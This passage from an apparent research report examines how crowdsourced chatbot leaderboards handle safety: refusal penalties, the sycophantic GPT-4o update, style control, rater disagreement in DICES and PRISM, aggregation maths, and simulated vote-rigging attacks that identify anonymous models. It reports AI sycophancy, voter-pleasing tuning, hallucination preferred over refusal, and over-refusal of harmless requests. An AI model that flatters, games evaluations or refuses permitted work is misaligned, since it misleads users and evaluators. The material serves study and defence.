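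Human judges don't always dislike caution, either. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared arena votes with two other human preference datasets, MultiPref and PRISM. Arena voters were roughly indifferent to whether an answer was less harmful or raised ethical considerations, whereas people in the other two datasets favoured such answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined preference data in which people rejected toxic answers more often, and refusals made little difference to which answer they chose. The penalty on Chatbot Arena therefore probably depends on who votes, what they ask and the site's judging instructions.

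### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users liked the new version in tests, but it turned out to be sycophantic, meaning overly flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained what happened in two articles. The feedback came from within a product, not from arena votes, but the case shows that users can like an update that makes a model worse for them.

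For this update, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals, the scores used in training to mark which of a model's answers were good. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first article, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

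Before a release, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and compares it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the GPT-4o update. The company's automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users.

Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

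The update reached all users on April 25. Over the next two days, OpenAI concluded from early use, user feedback and its own checks that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28.

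Arena voters compare two anonymous answers, while a thumbs-up rates one answer from a chatbot that the user knows and may have confided in for months. OpenAI also trained the model directly on these ratings, so flaws in them had much more influence than they would in a ranking. The case is therefore not evidence of how much flattery affects arena scores.

Chatbot Arena voters face the same limit, because they judge an answer before seeing its consequences. Somebody who has just been told that quitting their job is a brilliant idea may sincerely prefer that answer. Asking more people the same question in a larger test wouldn't have solved this. User feedback helped OpenAI spot the problem after release, but by then people were reacting to the model's behaviour in daily use.

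Praise from users can also mean that a model did something unsafe. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined the comments people make to chatbots during conversations. Many prompts that came with positive comments were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to keep going.

### Flattery and confident mistakes

Experiments show fairly clearly that people like agreeable chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third in an even split. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but not more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions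 and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found a clear preference for chatbots that validate the user, even though their answers could worsen the user's judgement.

The effect in actual arena votes looks smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how strongly answers validated the user in Chatbot Arena and two other datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was correct. Winning answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If someone correctly says that a medicine is dangerous in pregnancy, a voter should prefer the answer that agrees.

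The average effect of flattery may be small because people often use arenas for tasks, such as fixing code, that give a model little opportunity to flatter. But an average over all prompts can hide a stronger effect in conversations about relationships or health, where flattery can do the most harm. Even a small average effect could also change the order at the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close.

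Voters can prefer a confident mistake to an admission of ignorance for similar reasons. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinated (made-up) ones, and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, people and AI models compared deliberately flawed answers and rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. If a model doesn't know a safe drug dose, the safe answer is to say so, but voters could easily prefer an invented number.

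### What style control can remove

Arena does correct for one kind of superficial appeal. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced an adjustment called style control in 2024. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, s_A and s_B are the models' strengths. The z values describe how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The γ (gamma) values measure how much each difference affects the vote. For length, z₁ is the difference divided by the total:

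z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. A 20-word gap gives a z₁ of 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 words, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. Arena estimates the γ values from the votes at the same time as the strengths. If γ₁ were 0.6 and a model's answers were typically twice as long as its opponents', length would account for 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2 units of strength, or about 35 arena points, and the model's score would no longer include them.

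After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. In 2025, Arena tried also adjusting for the number of emojis in an answer and its tone, which a Gemini model classified. Answers with a very positive tone had won 64% of their battles against neutral ones. The new terms lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned to please voters, and raised that of Claude 3.7.

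These corrections are based on past votes rather than an experiment, so they can also remove credit that a model deserves. For example, a voter may prefer a longer answer because the extra length explains the reasoning. The effects also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary formula for its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes there differently.

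The main limitation of style control for safety is that it only adjusts for features somebody has chosen to measure. "Your plan is brilliant" and "Your plan is reckless" have the same length and formatting. Adjusting for tone might catch some gushing praise, but it could miss a calm answer that endorses a bad plan. Adjusting for length also doesn't remove the penalty for refusals, which was still 37 percentage points for ethical refusals in Pasch's first regression, which included length.

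Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang mention that the formula could also include words associated with refusal, so that models would not lose points just for refusing more often than others. But this correction would treat a refusal to explain how to kill a computer process the same as a refusal to help poison a neighbour. It would remove the penalty for over-refusal without rewarding models for refusing harmful requests. To treat the two differently, Arena would need to label which requests were harmful, and the safety judgement would then come from those labels, not from the votes.

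## How far raters disagree about safety: DICES and PRISM

Labelling harmful answers helps a ranking only if people broadly agree on the labels, and often they don't. In DICES, a Google dataset, 104 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations and agreed only somewhat more than they would have by chance. In PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from around the world, models moved several places in the ranking depending on whose ratings counted. Some disagreement comes from carelessness and some from rater heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences in how people judge the same answers. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for such differences, and it is not obvious how they affect its rankings.

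### 350 conversations, 104 judges

*DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, collects safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into an unsafe answer. The larger of its two samples has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. For the smaller, DICES-350, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers then dropped 19 of these raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Most datasets of this type have only three to five ratings per conversation, too few to show whether a disagreement is due to chance.

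After checking that they understood the conversation, raters of DICES-350 answered 16 questions about safety, which covered five subjects:

- content that could help cause serious and immediate harm
- unfair bias, including incitement to hatred
- misinformation
- taking sides on politics or controversial topics
- breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand

A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the broad definition, which counts a chatbot's response as unsafe whether it promotes a soft drink or helps somebody hurt a neighbour.

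Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A version of this measure for comparing two groups came to 0.175 between men and women. If two people gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as the raters did, they would differ on about 52% of conversations. An alpha of 0.175 means a man and a woman from the pool differed on about 43%.

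Combinations of race and gender showed larger differences than either alone:

| Raters | Number | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 |

White men stood out most, agreeing with each other more than with other raters, largely because they called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. This was the only result of its kind that remained significant after correcting for the number of groups tested, but the group had only nine raters. Age made no significant difference on its own, whereas in HUMAINE it mattered more than any other trait. Prabhakaran and colleagues warn that alpha may understate agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other.

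The gaps between groups depended on the conversation's topic. In one conversation, a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait for their return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) suggest that the history of racist violence in America explains the gap.

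Homan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to both DICES samples. As experts' ratings of a conversation's harm rose from benign to extreme, the estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call it unsafe rose from 20% to 53%. For white raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely, so a single "Asian" category would have hidden both effects. These estimates come from small groups, and only ten raters were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues contradict themselves about whether older or younger raters were more cautious.

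Experts also disagreed with the crowd in DICES-350, where a trust and safety specialist labelled each conversation and other experts checked the label. In 30% of conversations, the experts said unsafe and most of the crowd said safe. The reverse happened in only 4%. If the crowd had just been careless, the disagreements should have been less one-sided. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they may have been stricter about company policy. Recruiting another hundred raters wouldn't have removed the disagreement.

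### PRISM and the choice of voters

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied preferences on subjects where they expected people to disagree. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 models. Each participant was meant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They collected 8,011 conversations.

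PRISM's participants rated how good the answers were, so it doesn't contain a safety ranking. It is still useful here because it includes conversations about abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, where people disagree about what a responsible answer is.

The model ranking depended on who was sampled. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. The ranking also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did very well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the results varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate.

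Several participants disagreed about the answers even when they had asked almost identical questions, such as whether God exists.

In another experiment, the researchers took the favourite model of a random group of participants and checked how well it would suit the rest of the population if everybody had to use it. Bigger groups generally made better choices. When 100 white Americans chose, the result was slightly better for the American population on average than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose, but it was worse for people who weren't white.

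No model came close to pleasing everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice out of four.

### Newer models, same disagreement

The chatbots in DICES and PRISM are out of date, but people don't agree much more now. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people judged how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale similar to alpha. A low figure was likely, because the researchers chose images that had divided trained raters.

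Raters scored how harmful they found each item and how harmful they thought others would find it. When they answered for themselves, a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater with a probability of 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with a probability of 0.55. When they answered for others, these probabilities fell to 0.53 and 0.52. Part of the disagreement therefore depends on whose safety people have in mind. When a leaderboard's question is only "which is safer?", each voter decides whose safety to consider. *Just a strange pic* (2025), which also found higher harm scores from women, suggests that people may be more sensitive to images in categories that often depict people like them.

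Trained professionals disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same eight-criterion scoring guide to rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages from people in distress. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want, and was lowest for answers about suicide and self-harm. The gaps between raters were as large as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

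In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent explanation. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one emphasised the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that a larger panel could not resolve this disagreement. That seems right if resolving it means getting everyone to agree, but a larger panel could at least show how common each approach is, which three people cannot.

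Replacing people with AI judges doesn't eliminate disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), several AI models labeled the same examples as safe or unsafe, and any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them.

There is also evidence that raters disagree most on borderline cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had raters judge prompts that an AI safety filter had misjudged. They agreed only moderately overall, and most on prompts that were completely harmful or completely safe. A leaderboard could get more consistent votes by using only clear cases, but the leading models probably differ least on those.

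### One score for a divided crowd

An arena has to reduce this disagreement to one score per model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when votes depend on "hidden context", a single set of Bradley-Terry scores ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often, on average, they are preferred to the others. Hidden context is anything that affects a vote but isn't in the data, such as who the voter is or whether they were thinking about safety or helpfulness. The proof assumes unlimited votes and equal weight for every pair of options.

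If the formula predicts a lower average win rate than a model actually has, raising that model's score improves the fit. At the best fit, the predicted and actual averages match for every model. A model with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the models in the same order as their actual average win rates.

Suppose 60% of voters rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

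| Battle | The 60% choose | The 40% choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A wins 60% |
| A against C | A | C | A wins 60% |
| B against C | B | B | B wins 100% |

A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its average win rate is 0.6. B loses to A more often than it wins but always beats C, so its average is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7. C's average is (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2. B therefore ranks first, although A would lead if C were removed. On the arena scale, the best-fitting scores put B about 53 points above A and A about 216 above C. The formula predicts that B would win 58% of its battles against A, but B actually wins 40%.

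*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. In this example, though, B is a reasonable winner because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of voters rank A last. If they do so because A is dangerous for them, choosing B protects them.

Crowdsourced pairwise votes don't reliably rank models on safety, because a vote records which answer someone preferred but not how much was at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Training the chatbot on users' votes makes it mention the grant less. Most users then have slightly less to read, but a few may lose their chance of affording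 college.

The same can happen with safety. Suppose 90% of voters find model A slightly more pleasant than model B, while the other 10% vote for B because A's answers are dangerous for them. With only two models, the Borda count is a majority vote, and A leads by about 380 points. A would have the same lead if the 10% only disliked its tone.

More votes wouldn't help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options correctly by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also proved that a single score gives the right ranking if the differences between voters behave like random noise with the same spread for every option. Careless clicking might come close to meeting that condition, but a disagreement over how one particular model talks about suicide would not, because it affects that model far more than the others.

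They tested for this problem using comparisons in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained AI models on these votes to score answers, then had the models score pairs of one safe and one harmful answer to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. The model trained only on harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of pairs, compared with 25% for the model trained on both kinds of vote. Asking arena voters "which is better?" mixes the two criteria in much the same way.

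The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Ranking answers by the middle of the range put the harmful answer first 32% of the time. Ranking them by the bottom of the range did so only 13% of the time and was just as accurate about helpfulness. An answer that some raters love and others consider harmful has a wide range, so it ranks lower when the bottom of the range is used.

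### A leaderboard for more than one kind of voter

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (January 2026), Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues object that Arena's formula treats every vote as if it came from one "average" person. They give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% from f to a. In another, ten equal groups have ten different rankings, and everybody's favourite is a, b or c. Every pair of models gets the same result in both populations, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives both the same ranking, with a, b and c on top.

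Trying the top three models works well in the second population, but for 40% of people in the first, those are the three models they like least.

The paper's alternative is a "locally stable" ranking. The top k models fail its test if more than 1/k of all users prefer a particular model outside the top k to every model in it. In the first population, the top three fail because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. Moving f into the top three would fix this. The test applies to every k, from one to the length of the full ranking.

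To build such a list, the algorithm selects a batch of models that suits many users, finds the users that batch serves badly, selects a smaller batch for them, and repeats. This requires several comparisons from the same person, and the number grows roughly in proportion to k.

The mathematical guarantee limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 16/k for a single list of k models, and at best to about 64/k for a full ranking. For a top ten, the limit is about 160% of users, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The same is true of a full ranking until the list is longer than 64 models.

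The algorithms did much better in tests. Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models in a set of 140,000 LMArena votes and simulated users whose tastes clustered around the rankings for 20 types of prompt. When the clusters were tight, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. For the top five, this meant that more than a fifth of the simulated users preferred some excluded model to all five. Both of the paper's ranking algorithms passed at every list length. Passing was easiest when tastes within each cluster varied widely, because there was no large bloc of users to leave out.

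These users were simulated because the algorithm has to choose each comparison based on earlier answers, which isn't possible with votes that have already been collected. The simulation also assumes that people differ by type of prompt. It doesn't show how many real Arena visitors the current ranking serves badly.

The bigger problem for safety is that local stability gives a large minority a model it likes near the top of the list but doesn't keep a harmful model off. With k equal to one, the list fails only if more than 100% of users prefer another model, which is impossible, so any model may be first. Even with a top ten, a group of 10% is too small to make the list fail. That may be acceptable for people choosing a chatbot for themselves, because they can skip the models they dislike. It doesn't help the target of a phishing email, who has no say in which model the sender uses.

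### Noise to average away, or information to report?

Researchers usually treat disagreement among raters as noise, so they average several ratings or take the majority and expect the errors to cancel out. This approach has some merit. Some disagreement does come from poor work, and researchers removed about one in seven of the original DICES-350 raters for that reason. *Paved with True Intents* combined the ratings of people who agreed only moderately, and the combined labels still trained a better safety filter than the dataset's original labels did. Some questions also have a right answer. If a third of raters think a dangerous drug dose is safe, they are wrong, and their view doesn't belong in a safety score.

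The opposing view is that disagreement is information and that a ranking should report it. The psychiatrists' interviews support this, as does a study of hate speech, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). Some of its raters highlighted the same words in a post but labelled it differently. They had evidently read the post carefully and disagreed about what counts as hate speech. The study had no data on their backgrounds, so it can't show whether culture or personal taste explains the difference.

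Averaging can also hide a failure that affects one group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) used DICES-350 to check whether AI judges could stand in for human raters. Four models passed when the test pooled all the raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latino raters.

The second view fits much better if the safety threshold is meant to protect a minority. In the lynching conversation, if 12% of the rater pool were Black and everyone else judged as the white raters did, about 40% of the pool would call the answer unsafe (0.12 × 70% + 0.88 × 36%). A majority rule would pass the answer as safe, while a rule applied to each group separately would flag it. A bigger pool with the same make-up would make the majority result more certain.

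Arena votes can't support such a rule because they produce only relative scores, which an organiser can't compare with a fixed limit. DICES asked raters about one conversation at a time, so an organiser can compare each group's share of "unsafe" verdicts with a limit.

Applying a limit to each demographic group also requires many more raters. With 23 Black raters, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. If an organiser checked dozens of groups that small, some would exceed the limit by chance, and a model might fail as a result. Strict limits could also push developers towards refusing harmless requests on sensitive topics, which would harm the same minorities. And the people at risk may not match any group on a demographic form. Someone with an eating disorder, for example, could be of any age or race. For risks like these, an organiser would do better to recruit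 people with experience of the problem, or clinicians who treat it, and publish their verdicts separately from the general public's.

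## Rigged votes: attacks on Chatbot Arena and the defences added

Someone could cast strategic votes, which are meant to move a ranking rather than report the voter's own judgement. The last three sections assumed that voters, however divided or careless, weren't doing this. In simulations on copies of Chatbot Arena's data, several hundred to a few thousand such votes changed the order of the leading models. There appears to be no confirmed case on the live site, though betting markets now pay out on the result. The ranking can also be fragile without an attacker. In one widely used set of 57,477 votes, removing two changes which model comes first.

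### How anonymity fails

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names, so a voter who favours one company can only judge the answers or guess which came from that company's model. Such guesses help rival models as often as the favoured one.

An attacker can often identify a model from its answers, though. The easiest test is to ask "Who are you?" In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that this revealed the maker or model family more than 90% of the time. Since Chatbot Arena discards votes from such conversations, the researchers turned to ordinary prompts. They collected answers from 22 models and trained a simple program to recognise one model by the words it used. With well-chosen prompts, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Using only the length of an answer gave about 70%, compared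 with 50% for guessing.

Harmful requests, along with maths and programming questions, were among the prompts that most reliably revealed which model was answering. One likely reason is that each model has its own stock phrases for refusing. If an arena collected more harmful requests to rank safety, its models would therefore be easier to identify than those in an ordinary arena.

Identifying the target model would be harder in practice than the 95% figure suggests. Half of the answers in the test came from the target, but in an arena with 129 models, it would appear in only about 16 of every 1,000 battles. A program that was wrong 5% of the time would recognise it in about 15 of those and raise at least 49 false alarms in the other 984. Each false alarm would waste a vote on another model, which would slow the attack but not reverse it.

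Developers could do better than this because they can recognise their own model's answers. A developer could log everything its model writes and check answers against the log, or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words.

Someone trying to rig a safety vote might not need to know the models' names, because they can still see which response is a refusal. They could help cautious models by voting for every refusal, or hurt them by voting against every refusal. These votes would look exactly like sincere ones.

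### A thousand votes in a copy of the arena

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated how many votes an attack would take by simulating one on a copy of Chatbot Arena's records, which contained 1.67 million votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker entered battles between randomly chosen models and voted only when the program classified one of them as the target. The table gives some of the results.

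| Change in rank | Votes | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, from 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, from 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama-13B, from 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. GPT-4o was harder to push down because it already had 77,509 votes, four to five times as many as ChatGPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

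The Bradley-Terry formula gives similar results for the current leaderboard. Suppose a model has won half its battles against equally rated opponents. It would need about 800 false wins to gain ten points if it had 27,000 votes, like the leader in September 2026, but only about 90 if it had 3,000, like a newcomer. On a safety board where each model had 400 decisive votes, about a dozen would be enough. The shortage of safety votes described earlier therefore makes a safety ranking easier to rig as well as less precise.

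The number of battles is a bigger obstacle to an attacker than the number of votes. The average user in the dataset had cast 3.5 votes, so 35,000 battles match the activity of 10,000 average users.

### Votes on other models' battles

By early 2025, Chatbot Arena had more than 190 models, so each appeared in only about 1% of battles. An attacker who votes only when the target model appears makes no use of the other 99%. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that votes in those battles can also improve the target's ranking.

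This is because the formula fits all the scores together. If the target is just behind a rival, a vote for a third model over that rival lowers the rival's score and helps the target overtake it. A battle that involves neither the target nor the rival can also help. If the target has often beaten one of the two models, a vote for that model raises that model's score and makes the target's past wins over it count for more.

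Min and colleagues tested vote rigging on a copy of the arena's history with about 1.7 million votes. Over about 27,000 new votes, Phi-3-small rose 15 places with rigging and one place without it. The rigged votes were about 1.6% of the total. In a similar test with 20,000 votes and several target models, an attacker who manipulated every battle raised the target about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who acted only when the target appeared.

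The 20,000-vote test assumed that the attacker knew both models in every battle. When half of the battles stayed anonymous, the gain fell to between four and six places, so imperfect anonymity still offers some protection. Adding 100,000 honest votes alongside the rigged ones offered less protection, reducing the gain by about one place.

In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to guess the models' identities while other people were also voting. An attacker with access to past votes raised a model's rank by five places on average, and one who could see only the published scores raised it by three.

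All these results come from simulations, which show how the formula responds to false votes but can't show whether Arena's staff would have noticed them.

### What the defences cost

An attacker who needs tens of thousands of battles can't plausibly enter them all as one visitor. The obvious solution is sybil voting, in which one person or program votes under many false identities. The name goes back to a 2002 paper by the computer scientist John Douceur. He argued that a network can't reliably stop one participant from posing as many unless a trusted authority vouches for people's identities, which an arena that lets anybody vote without an account doesn't have.

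Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked on defences with Chatbot Arena's developers, three of whom joined the study. They didn't expect to stop a rich attacker, who could simply hire people to vote, so they tried to make attacks expensive. They estimate the cost as follows:

Total cost = (N / m) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of the identification program

Here N is the number of actions, such as battles or votes, and m is the number the site allows per account. N / m is rounded up to a whole number of accounts. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the only significant cost is the identification program, which the researchers put at no more than $440. Chatbot Arena has always had some defences, so this figure does not reflect the actual cost of an attack.

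Requiring people to log in makes false accounts harder to create, because an attacker needs a separate email address, phone number or social media profile for each one. Honest visitors usually have one already. But the researchers acknowledge that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. This could matter especially for safety, because people who would anonymously ask a chatbot about an overdose, or try to talk it into something forbidden, may hesitate if their phone number is attached.

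Vote limits force an attacker to buy more accounts. With a limit of 50 battles per account, the 45,000 battles that put Gemini first would take 900 accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' activity, for example the median, but that would stop up to half of those users from voting as much as they do now. In 2024 the site capped daily votes from each internet address, which can also affect people who share a connection at a university or office. According to Arena's current FAQ, visitors can vote as often as they like, so it isn't clear how strict any limit is today.

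Bot checks are meant to stop programs from voting. Chatbot Arena already used Cloudflare, a service that screens web traffic, and was adding Google's reCAPTCHA when the study came out in January 2025. The site could also require a puzzle for every vote, but that would annoy honest visitors, and an attacker could pay a service to solve the puzzles.

Giving less weight to repeated prompts might be more effective. The attacker would have to train the identification program for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 for 45,000 battles. But a developer that recognised its own watermark would avoid this cost, and votes from honest visitors who asked a common question would count for less.

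The site can also look for odd voting patterns. In the version that Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested, it estimates from past data how likely an ordinary user would be to make each of a person's choices. It combines these probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, into one number:

T = −2 × ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

A higher T means a more unusual voting record. The site simulates many ordinary users who cast the same number of votes, and flags a user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least that high. By design, this also flags about 1% of honest users, or nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the dataset. An attacker who spreads votes over many accounts leaves little evidence in each.

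The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent. It did not catch attackers who followed the public leaderboard in those battles, because their votes looked like those of ordinary users. The researchers found that adding random errors to the published scores would expose these attackers, because they would copy the errors. But this would also make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else, which defeats much of the purpose of protecting it.

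Min and colleagues tried a simpler filter. If past scores give one model more than a 70% chance of winning, the filter discards any vote for the other. Rigging every battle still raised the target model six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter also discards many honest votes. When the favourite has a 75% chance of winning, every honest vote for the underdog is lost, which is a quarter of the honest votes between the two.

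Votes for a weaker model over a stronger one may be the most important for a safety ranking, yet the filter would remove them. Suppose a model is excellent in general but gives dangerous answers about medicines. It would mostly beat weaker models but lose to them on questions about medicines, and those losses would be filtered out. Detecting unusual users has a similar problem, because somebody with an eating disorder may have good reasons to vote differently from everyone else.

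Recruiting voters, as Prolific does, largely avoids false identities, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that a controlled group of raters may not resemble the people who use the models.

### Careless votes

Careless votes can also change the rankings, even when nobody is trying to rig them. Arenas give free access to expensive chatbots, and some visitors may click any button to get to the next answer. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced some votes in the 57,477-vote dataset with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed 21st. With 1%, only Mistral-7B moved, by two places.

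Three models are too few to show how much careless voting disturbs a whole leaderboard, and nobody knows what share of real votes is careless. The Bradley-Terry formula suggests that a much larger sample of votes would be less affected. If a tenth of the votes are random, a model that should win 64% of its battles wins 62.6%, so a lead of 100 points shrinks to about 90. Other leads shrink too, so random votes change the order mainly when the gaps between models are small or there are few votes. Deliberately rigged votes push the ranking in one direction, and collecting more of them increases the error.

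Careless votes are hard to remove because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve education. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, but their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A site that removed voters for disagreeing with others would have removed these students too. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which would make random clicking less attractive but also take up honest voters' time.

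### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined how much a ranking can depend on a few votes when nobody has tampered with any. They searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place.

The researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, because trying every combination of votes would take far too long. Surprising votes matter most. If a model with a 95% chance of winning wins, the result is only 0.05 above the formula's prediction, but if it loses, the result is 0.95 below. The researchers removed the votes with the largest estimated effect, then recalculated all the scores to check that the order had actually changed.

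In the 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. Both were defeats for a version of GPT-4 in second place, against models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved ahead of another version of GPT-4. The same search on other data gave these results:

| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
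| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

This is less serious than it sounds, because the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied and a few results can decide almost any close contest. Basketball rankings have the same weakness, even though nobody disputes who won the games. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset in the table, the leader stayed first in all 100.

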